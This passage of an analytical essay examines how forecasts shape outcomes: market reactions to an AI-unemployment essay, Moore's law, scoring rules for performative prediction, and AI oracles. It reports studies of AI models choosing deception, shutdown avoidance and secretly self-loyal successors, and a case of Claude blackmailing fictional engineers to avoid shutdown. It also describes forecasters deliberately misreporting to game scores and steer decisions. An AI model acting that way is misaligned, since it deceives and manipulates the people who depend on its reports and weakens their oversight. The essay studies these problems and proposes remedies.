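The best evidence for the essay's influence is which shares fell. Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* (2026) notes that the essay singled out payment companies, software and private credit, and that all three sectors dropped on Monday. Tariffs would normally hurt retailers that import their goods, yet retailers held up and Walmart rose. The drop in software shares is weaker evidence because they had already been falling for weeks. The essay therefore probably caused much of the fall in payment and delivery companies and some of the fall in software. One day's prices can't show how much of the 1% fall in the whole index it caused.

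Even if the essay caused the entire fall in share prices, its forecast of mass unemployment would be self-fulfilling only if the fall reduced spending enough to put people out of work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10% fall in share prices lasting until mid-2026 would lower US economic growth by about half a percentage point. At that rate, a lasting 1% fall would lower growth by only 0.05 percentage points. The S&P 500 also recovered about three-quarters of its loss the next day.

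### Was the scenario plausible?

One of the quick rebuttals came from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which pointed out that job adverts for software engineers were up 11% on the year before and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. It also argued that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than office work currently uses, which would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers these arguments in detail.

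The job figures show that the crisis hadn't started, which is weak evidence against a story set two years later. The argument about computing power is better, though it depends on how fast the cost of running AI falls.

Economists mostly criticized the essay's prediction that spending would collapse. They argued that if AI produces many more goods, the owners will earn income from selling them and will spend or invest it. Krugman adds that cheaper goods would leave other consumers with more money to spend. He allows one exception, in which the people and companies that lose from AI have large debts and must cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence for this, but the essay describes something close to it, with mortgage defaults and failing software companies.

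A slower version of the scenario has better historical support. During the "Engels' pause" in Britain's industrial revolution, output per person grew while wages stagnated. The tech analyst Paul Kedrosky raised this precedent during the debate. In such an economy, workers could do badly for decades without total spending collapsing.

### Moore's law as a shared target

A forecast can also change the outcome by giving an industry something to aim at. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a future co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised the rate to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how this trend, known as Moore's law, became a shared plan, which the American chip industry used as the baseline for its official technology roadmaps in the 1990s.

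A target like Moore's law is useful because chipmakers and their suppliers depend on each other. A company that makes chip-printing machines must start designing them years before anyone buys them, and it will lose money if its customers aren't ready. If everyone expects the same rate of progress, they can all invest on the same schedule. Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it.

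The target can't explain the whole trend, which had already lasted for decades when the industry published its 1994 roadmap. Progress also slowed in the 2010s as transistors became harder to shrink, even though chipmakers still had strong reasons to meet the target.

### Do forecasts speed up an AI race?

Sarma and colleagues suggest that optimistic forecasts of AGI attract money and talent, which may bring it about sooner, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. This is plausible, but they offer no data on how large the effect is.

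The "missile gap" of the late 1950s suggests that a wrong forecast of a rival's strength can feed an arms race. US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Politicians campaigned on closing the gap, and the US expanded its own missile force, though it also had other reasons to do so. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles. In the *Intelligence Rising* games, too, governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes turned to force.

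There are also reasons to expect a small effect. AI companies can see their own models' progress and revenue, so they need outside forecasts less than almost anyone else does. A forecast that dangerous AI will arrive soon can also lead officials to regulate it, and *AI 2027* was published partly as a warning. The Citrini essay also assumed very capable AI, but the visible reaction was that investors sold shares in companies that AI might replace. Shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies need, rose slightly that Monday.

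Forecasts that advanced AI is imminent probably influence governments more than companies, since governments know less about what is happening inside AI laboratories. Nobody has shown whether these forecasts speed up or slow down AI development overall. A forecaster who withheld an early date to avoid encouraging a race to build AI would also keep it from people who might use it to prepare.

### AI systems as readers

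Language models are trained on internet text, including predictions that AI will deceive people and seize power. A model might learn from these predictions that AIs behave this way and act accordingly, which would help make the predictions true.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. They gave each version thousands of imaginary situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. One situation came from a passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 plans how to build its successor. The model had to choose whether to make its own successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model.

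For the two versions with added text, AI systems wrote millions of documents, from news articles to science fiction, about AIs in similar situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers had no documents written for some of the questions, to see whether the effects would generalise.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
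| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misaligned AI had a small effect, which disappeared on the held-back questions, so the model may have learned what AIs do in particular situations without becoming worse in general. A model guessing at random would score 50%, so part of the rise from 45% to 51% could be confusion. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, which extended to the held-back questions. This is better evidence that ordinary web text makes models somewhat worse. It doesn't show that forecasts cause this, because the filter also removed fiction, news and research.

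The researchers then gave all four versions the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. After this, the version trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that exposure to plenty of bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of it. But adding such documents only near the end of the initial training could leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The benefit of documents about well-behaved AI also lasted. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary web text version.

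These models were far smaller than the leading ones and couldn't carry out long tasks, and the researchers trained each version only once. Evidence about a leading model comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in a 2025 test to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* concludes that this behaviour came largely from the initial training on text, and that later training had failed to discourage it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes the company as saying it believes the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". This explanation is a developer's judgement about its own model, and is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

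None of this is a good reason to stop publishing warnings about AI, because people have no other way to get them and developers can choose their models' training data. Developers can filter out forecasts or add examples of good behaviour, and adding examples worked much better in the experiment.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Researchers can see what happened after a forecast was published, but not what would have happened without it. The forecast and the outcome also tend to share causes. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) gives the example of Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that Biden would withdraw from the election rose from about 19% before the debate to about 50% the next day, and he withdrew in July. Donors and party leaders may have reacted to those odds, but they had also watched the debate.

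Nechepurenko argues that politicians, donors and journalists respond to public probabilities much more than voters do. He expects a probability to have the most influence when it is easy to find and understand, people trust it, it doesn't quickly reverse, and people are trying to guess what others will do. A forecast can meet these conditions without being accurate. In the 2024 US election, the most visible betting market was the least accurate of those compared.

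Experiments that show a forecast to some people and not to others have produced mixed evidence about how forecasts affect voters. Such experiments would also miss much of what matters in a bank run or a riot, where people act because they expect everyone else to have seen the same forecast.

A forecast's effect on the outcome would be easier to measure if the forecast triggered a response at a fixed threshold. If many regions had to introduce emergency payments whenever the forecast probability of unrest exceeded 30%, researchers could compare regions just above the threshold with regions just below it, which should be very similar apart from the payments. This would require at least dozens of regions, and officials would have to refrain from pushing forecasts above 30% to get the money.

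### Judging a warning after prevention

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 40% chance of unrest, the government introduces generous support payments, and the country stays calm. The forecast may have been right, and the payments then reduced the chance to 10%. Or it may have been a false alarm, and the chance was 10% all along. Calm was 90% likely in both cases, so it is no evidence for one over the other.

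A warning is easier to judge if it was ignored. Had the government done nothing, the probability of calm would have been 60% if the danger was real and 90% if it wasn't. Calm would then have been evidence that the warning was a false alarm, with a likelihood ratio of three to two.

A forecaster may warn that layoffs will cause anger and that the anger will cause riots. If the government then makes payments to the people laid off and no riots follow, checking the steps in her reasoning is more useful than checking only whether riots happened. Researchers can find out whether the layoffs happened and whether anger rose more among people who waited longer for their payments. They can also check whether the government acted because of her warning, since she deserves no credit for the lack of riots if it had already planned the payments.

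Places that didn't respond to a warning can help show whether the response elsewhere prevented the harm, as long as the places are comparable. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some countries that had prepared much less, including Italy, also had few problems. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but those countries also used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

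As with indicators, it helps if the forecaster writes down in advance what she expects to happen with and without a response to the forecast. Otherwise she can claim that she was right if riots break out and that she prevented them if they don't.

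## Scoring forecasters who can influence the outcome

A government that relies on forecasters will probably want to reward the accurate ones. But proper scoring rules such as the Brier score reward honesty only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. If people react to the forecast, a forecaster may get a better score by publishing a number she knows to be wrong, because the reaction can make the outcome easier to predict.

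### Stable and optimal predictions

*Performative prediction* is the machine-learning theory of predictions that change the distribution of what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out the theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020), with the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default. The bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the high rate makes default more likely.

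A prediction model has adjustable settings $\theta$. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data that appear once people act on the model's predictions, and let $\ell(Z;\theta)$ be the model's error on a case $Z$. The model's average error on those data is its *performative risk*:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

The settings appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data that test them. In ordinary machine learning, $D$ is the same whatever the model predicts. Once it varies, a "best" model can mean two different things:

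$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A *stable* model has the lowest error on the data it brings about, so those data give no reason to change it. An *optimal* model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would itself bring about. For a single probability and a strictly proper score, a stable prediction is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability of the event once the prediction has been made. An optimal prediction gets the best score but can differ from the resulting probability.

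Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In one version, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point the forecast rises above 50% adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 75%. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the chance of heads is then only 77%.

Developers often deal with changing data by retraining their models on the latest results. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this leads to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the predictions. In the running example, repeated revisions approach 25% because each point in the forecast moves the chance of unrest by only 0.6 points. If each point moved it by 1.4, a forecaster who started at 30% could revise to 18%, then 35%, then 11%, getting further from 25% each time.

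### Why the Brier score rewards a wrong forecast

Suppose again that AI progress is fast and that the government responds gradually, so a published forecast of $p$ makes the chance of serious unrest $r = 0.40 - 0.60p$ (for forecasts up to 50%). The forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2 = 0.4 - 1.4p + 2.2p^2$$

This is lowest at $p = 1.4/4.4$, or about 31.8%. The table splits the score into the forecast's error, $(p-r)^2$, and the outcome's unpredictability, $r(1-r)$.

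| Published forecast | Resulting chance of unrest | Error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 31.8% | 20.9% | 0.012 | 0.165 | 0.177 |
| 40.0% | 16.0% | 0.058 | 0.134 | 0.192 |

The honest forecast of 25% has no error, but it leaves the outcome less predictable. By exaggerating the danger, the forecaster frightens the government into paying more, which makes calm more certain and improves her score. She stops at 31.8% because beyond that point the growing error lowers her score more than the added certainty raises it.

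Exaggeration happens to reduce unrest here, but the Brier score would reward a push towards certain disaster just as readily. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and the chance of a run becomes

$$r(p) = p - 1.5(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

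Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning that announcing any of them makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the AI has no scoring incentive to prefer 10%, at which the bank will probably survive. The AI gets the best expected score, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 94.6%.

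### How far a better scoring rule can help

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. For each rule, they can construct a reaction whose only fixed point doesn't get the best score. If the reaction varies smoothly and is drawn from a broad enough range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. The exceptions require a coincidence, such as a fixed point of exactly 50% under the Brier score.

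The size of the misreport depends on how much influence the forecaster has. For yes-or-no events and the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probability is at most the forecaster's influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. The running example reaches this limit, since an influence of 0.6 times a distance of 18.2 percentage points gives a gap of 10.9 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly chosen reactions. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it caused was 0.10, about the same as when two of the five probabilities are each wrong by seven points. These reactions were random and linear, so the figure doesn't estimate the size of misreports in real forecasts.

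For a yes-or-no event, a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the resulting probability, if there is a known limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. One such rule makes the penalty for an error of a given size proportional to $e^{Kr}$, where $r$ is the true probability. If each one-point change in the forecast changes the event's probability by at most $L$ points, the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability is at most $L/K$. With $L = 0.6$ and $K = 60$, the forecaster in the running example would publish 24.4%, and the chance of unrest would be 25.4%.

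This rule keeps forecasts close to the truth, but it makes the stakes very uneven. A small mistake lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one part of the range and a few cents in another. They also prove that every rule that keeps forecasts this close to the truth has a similar defect. The government would also need to know the limit $L$ in advance, and no such limit exists for a government that acts only when the forecast is above 30%, because its response jumps at that threshold.

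With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small, even if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. This is a problem for scoring scenario weights, because a scenario set usually has at least three entries.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, avoids the problem for yes-or-no predictions by adding audits to the model and constructing a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. Another approach is to grade the forecaster only on her error and ignore how unpredictable the outcome was. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show how to estimate that error from repeated cases. If $n$ comparable regions receive the same forecast $p$ and a share $\hat{p}$ of them have unrest, the estimate is

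$$(\hat{p}-p)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}$$

The second term corrects for chance variation in $\hat{p}$. On average, the estimate is zero for a fixed point and positive for any other forecast, so forecasters can no longer improve their expected score by exaggerating. But the formula needs at least two cases, and far more to be informative, while the running example provides only one, the country's history between 2031 and 2035.

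### Why calibration isn't enough

If the government checks calibration instead, a forecaster can look calibrated when the response jumps at a threshold by choosing at random between two wrong numbers, as in the earlier case of 30% and 31%. An example from Perdomo shows how badly such forecasts can score.

In this example, the event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. If a forecaster publishes either 50% or very slightly more, with equal chances, the event will happen half the time. If the two numbers are close enough, she can pass any test that treats nearly identical forecasts alike.

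Her forecasts still don't distinguish one case from another, because she always says about 50%. Their expected Brier score is about 0.25, the worst any forecast can get in this example. If she had always published 0%, the event would have had a 1% chance, and her expected score would have been 0.01. Always publishing 100% would have earned the same score, because the event would have been almost certain to happen.

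Perdomo concludes that good predictors should sometimes steer events as well as match them. I would be wary of applying this to riots, since the score doesn't distinguish a forecaster who steers a country to near-certain calm from one who steers it to near-certain violence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, gives a hospital example of how accuracy can also be harmful in real decisions. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model expects a patient to die, the patient dies and the model appears to have been right. A government therefore has to judge separately whether a forecast was accurate and whether publishing it led to a good result.

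### Conditional forecasts as a remedy

The most practical solution is usually to forecast the outcome separately for each response, as in "40% with weak support, 10% with strong support". These two forecasts can both be correct even if the government acts only when the forecast probability is above 30%, a case in which no single forecast would be correct.

Boeken and colleagues give a similar example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecast of many infections leads officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the infections, while a forecast of few infections leads them to do nothing, so infections spread. Forecasting infections both with and without distancing avoids this problem. Climate scientists already take this approach when they project temperatures for several emissions scenarios.

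The remedy requires the condition to capture every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if all we know is which factors can influence which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when this requirement is met. In the running example, it can fail in at least three ways.

The forecast might influence the outcome through the public as well as the government. If people panic on reading that unrest has a 40% chance under weak support, that chance might rise to 50%. The forecaster could give separate forecasts with and without a panic, but two policies would then need four forecasts, and each further factor would multiply the number, as in a scenario grid.

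The condition might also be too coarse. "Strong support" covers both paying workers half their former pay and paying them all of it, and the forecast could influence which the government picks. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) makes the same point with a professor who asks which restaurant to visit. A forecaster can still influence what the professor orders there, which affects how much the professor enjoys the meal.

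The least obvious problem arises when the response and the outcome share a cause. Suppose every government would offer weak support without a forecast, and one in five is bankrupt and can't afford anything better. Under weak support, unrest follows 70% of the time in the bankrupt countries and 32.5% of the time in the others, or 40% overall. A forecaster publishes 40% as the chance of unrest under weak support, and every government that can afford strong support switches to it. Only bankrupt countries still offer weak support, so the rate of unrest under weak support rises to 70%. Publishing the forecast has made it wrong, although the effect of support in any given country hasn't changed. Separate forecasts for solvent and bankrupt governments would fix this.

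Keeping the forecast period short can also help. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasts that looked only a few weeks ahead, before new restrictions could have much effect. A forecast of next month's riots would be safer for the same reason, though it would come too late for a government that needs a year to set up a payment scheme.

### Options that nobody tries

Even when the condition captures every route, the government can score only the forecast for the policy it adopts, which gives forecasters a new incentive to lie.

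Suppose a country is close to collapse, and emergency payments would cut the chance of unrest from 90% to 50%. The government will choose whichever option has the lower forecast chance of unrest. An honest forecaster reports both figures, the government makes the payments, and her expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). A dishonest forecaster reports 90% without payments but 95% with them. The government does nothing, the chance of unrest stays at 90%, and her expected score is 0.09. Her false forecast is never tested because the payments are never made.

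In the original running example, an honest forecaster would score better, because the safer policy also has the more predictable outcome (a 10% risk against 40%). Honesty and a good score conflict when the best option has an uncertain outcome and the worst is almost certain to end in disaster, which is when a government most needs good advice.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010. They proved that if a decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, only a scoring rule that takes into account which outcomes the decision-maker wants can guarantee that a single forecaster forecasts the best option honestly and that the decision-maker picks it. Boeken and colleagues extend this negative conclusion to responses in general.

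*Decision markets* have the same difficulty. Traders buy and sell contracts on what will happen under each option, and the decision-maker reads the prices as conditional forecasts. Organisers normally cancel trades on rejected options, so traders can misprice an option without losing money if the false price leads to its rejection.

In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed solving this by having the decision-maker give every option some chance of selection and divide each score by the chance of the option selected. Suppose the government follows the forecasts 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time, and counts scores on the rare choice 20 times over. The honest forecaster then has an expected total of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, whichever option the government favours. The liar's total is 0.54, which is worse, so forecasters no longer gain by lying. However, the government would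 have to withhold the emergency payments one time in 20 to keep its forecasters honest. Hudson doubts that people can commit to such choices or know the exact probability of making each one.

The government could also pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out. If she earns 1 for calm and 0 for unrest, she expects 0.5 with the payments and 0.1 without them, so she wants the government to choose the payments. Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for accuracy, which must be smaller than the 0.4 gap so that she never gains by steering the government to the worse option. This is simple if only calm matters, but a real government would also have to put a value on taxes, civil liberties and the workers' welfare, and it would need to know roughly how large the gap was before asking for the forecast.

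### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes joint scoring, in which at least two forecasters make conditional forecasts and each is graded against the others. If $s_i$ is forecaster $i$'s ordinary score for the chosen option, with higher scores better, and there are $n$ forecasters, the joint score is

$$S_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j$$

Steering the government towards a predictable option makes everyone's forecast more accurate. Because the forecasters' scores always add up to zero, this gives none of them an advantage.

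In the emergency example, suppose one forecaster tells the truth and the other claims that payments would lead to a 95% chance of unrest. In Hudson's main version, the government believes the more favourable forecast for each option, so it makes the payments. The honest forecaster wins, with an expected Brier score of 0.25 against the liar's 0.45. If both lie, they tie, and either could win by switching to the truth.

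Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no forecaster could gain by changing only her own forecasts), the government takes its preferred option and every forecaster reports the truth about it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, options and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Zero-sum rules protect forecasts about the rejected options less well, because the government still doesn't observe those options' outcomes.

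The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but the political scientists in the running example disagree, putting the chance of unrest at 2%, 15% and 60%. A government that believes the most favourable forecast for each policy will often choose the policy with the most overoptimistic supporter. Hudson shows that averaging forecasts from two forecasters also works under standard assumptions about the decision-maker's preferences, but the theorem still assumes that the forecasters have the same knowledge.

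Hudson also tested the idea on small AI models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. One group trained on ordinary accuracy and could learn from its effect on the decision. These models became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker got worse results. Models trained on the zero-sum score avoided this. The score also reduced manipulation that models had already learned, and it worked faster when the two competing forecasts differed slightly than when they were identical. These results are encouraging about disagreement between forecasters, but the differences came from random noise within one model and were much milder than a real dispute between experts.

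### AI forecasters

Much of this research concerns AI systems. Some safety researchers have proposed building advanced AI as an *oracle*, which makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals of its own in the world. An oracle that picks its predictions for their effect on its score would undermine that proposal, because it would be using its forecasts to act on the world.

In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language models on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap was closing, and a straight-line extrapolation predicted that they would be equally accurate in late 2026, with wide uncertainty. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so the superforecasters' lead at that time is weak evidence of who is more accurate now. Even if a model beat the superforecasters, that wouldn't show whether a government can rely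 on its published forecasts. Benchmark questions are about events that the model's answers hardly affect, so a model that would manipulate outcomes could get the same score as one that wouldn't.

Training a model to predict past events gives it no direct reward for influence, because it can't change the past. Hudson lists several ways the problem could still arise:

- The model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score.
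- Developers or customers might keep whichever models score best, and so select for influence without intending to.
- A model trained only on history might behave differently once it knows that people will act on its forecasts.
- Developers might build powerful models by some method other than today's gradual adjustment of a model's settings.

A human panel has less opportunity to do this. Suppose the government publishes the average of 100 forecasts and scores each forecaster separately. Each has a hundredth of the influence of a single forecaster, 0.006 instead of 0.6. If each maximises her own expected score, they will all forecast 25.1%, and the chance of unrest will be 24.9%. A single AI with the same aim would forecast 31.8%. Using 100 copies of the AI wouldn't help if the copies reasoned alike and realised that they would all change their forecasts together.

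Human forecasters also rarely know how differently a government will react to a forecast of 32% than to one of 25%, and most would care more about riots in their own country than about their Brier score. An AI that advised hundreds of cities could learn from experience how officials respond, and it might have no goal that competes with improving its score. This is an argument about what such a system could do, and the experimental evidence comes from toy environments like Hudson's, where training deliberately rewarded influence.

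Developers could try to remove the AI's incentive to influence the outcome by asking it what would happen if nobody read its forecast. In the running example, the answer would be 40% if AI progress is fast. They would keep a random selection of forecasts sealed until the outcome was known, and grade the AI only on those. The AI couldn't improve its score by influencing anyone, because no one would have seen the graded forecasts. But some of the sealed forecasts might be warnings that the government needed.
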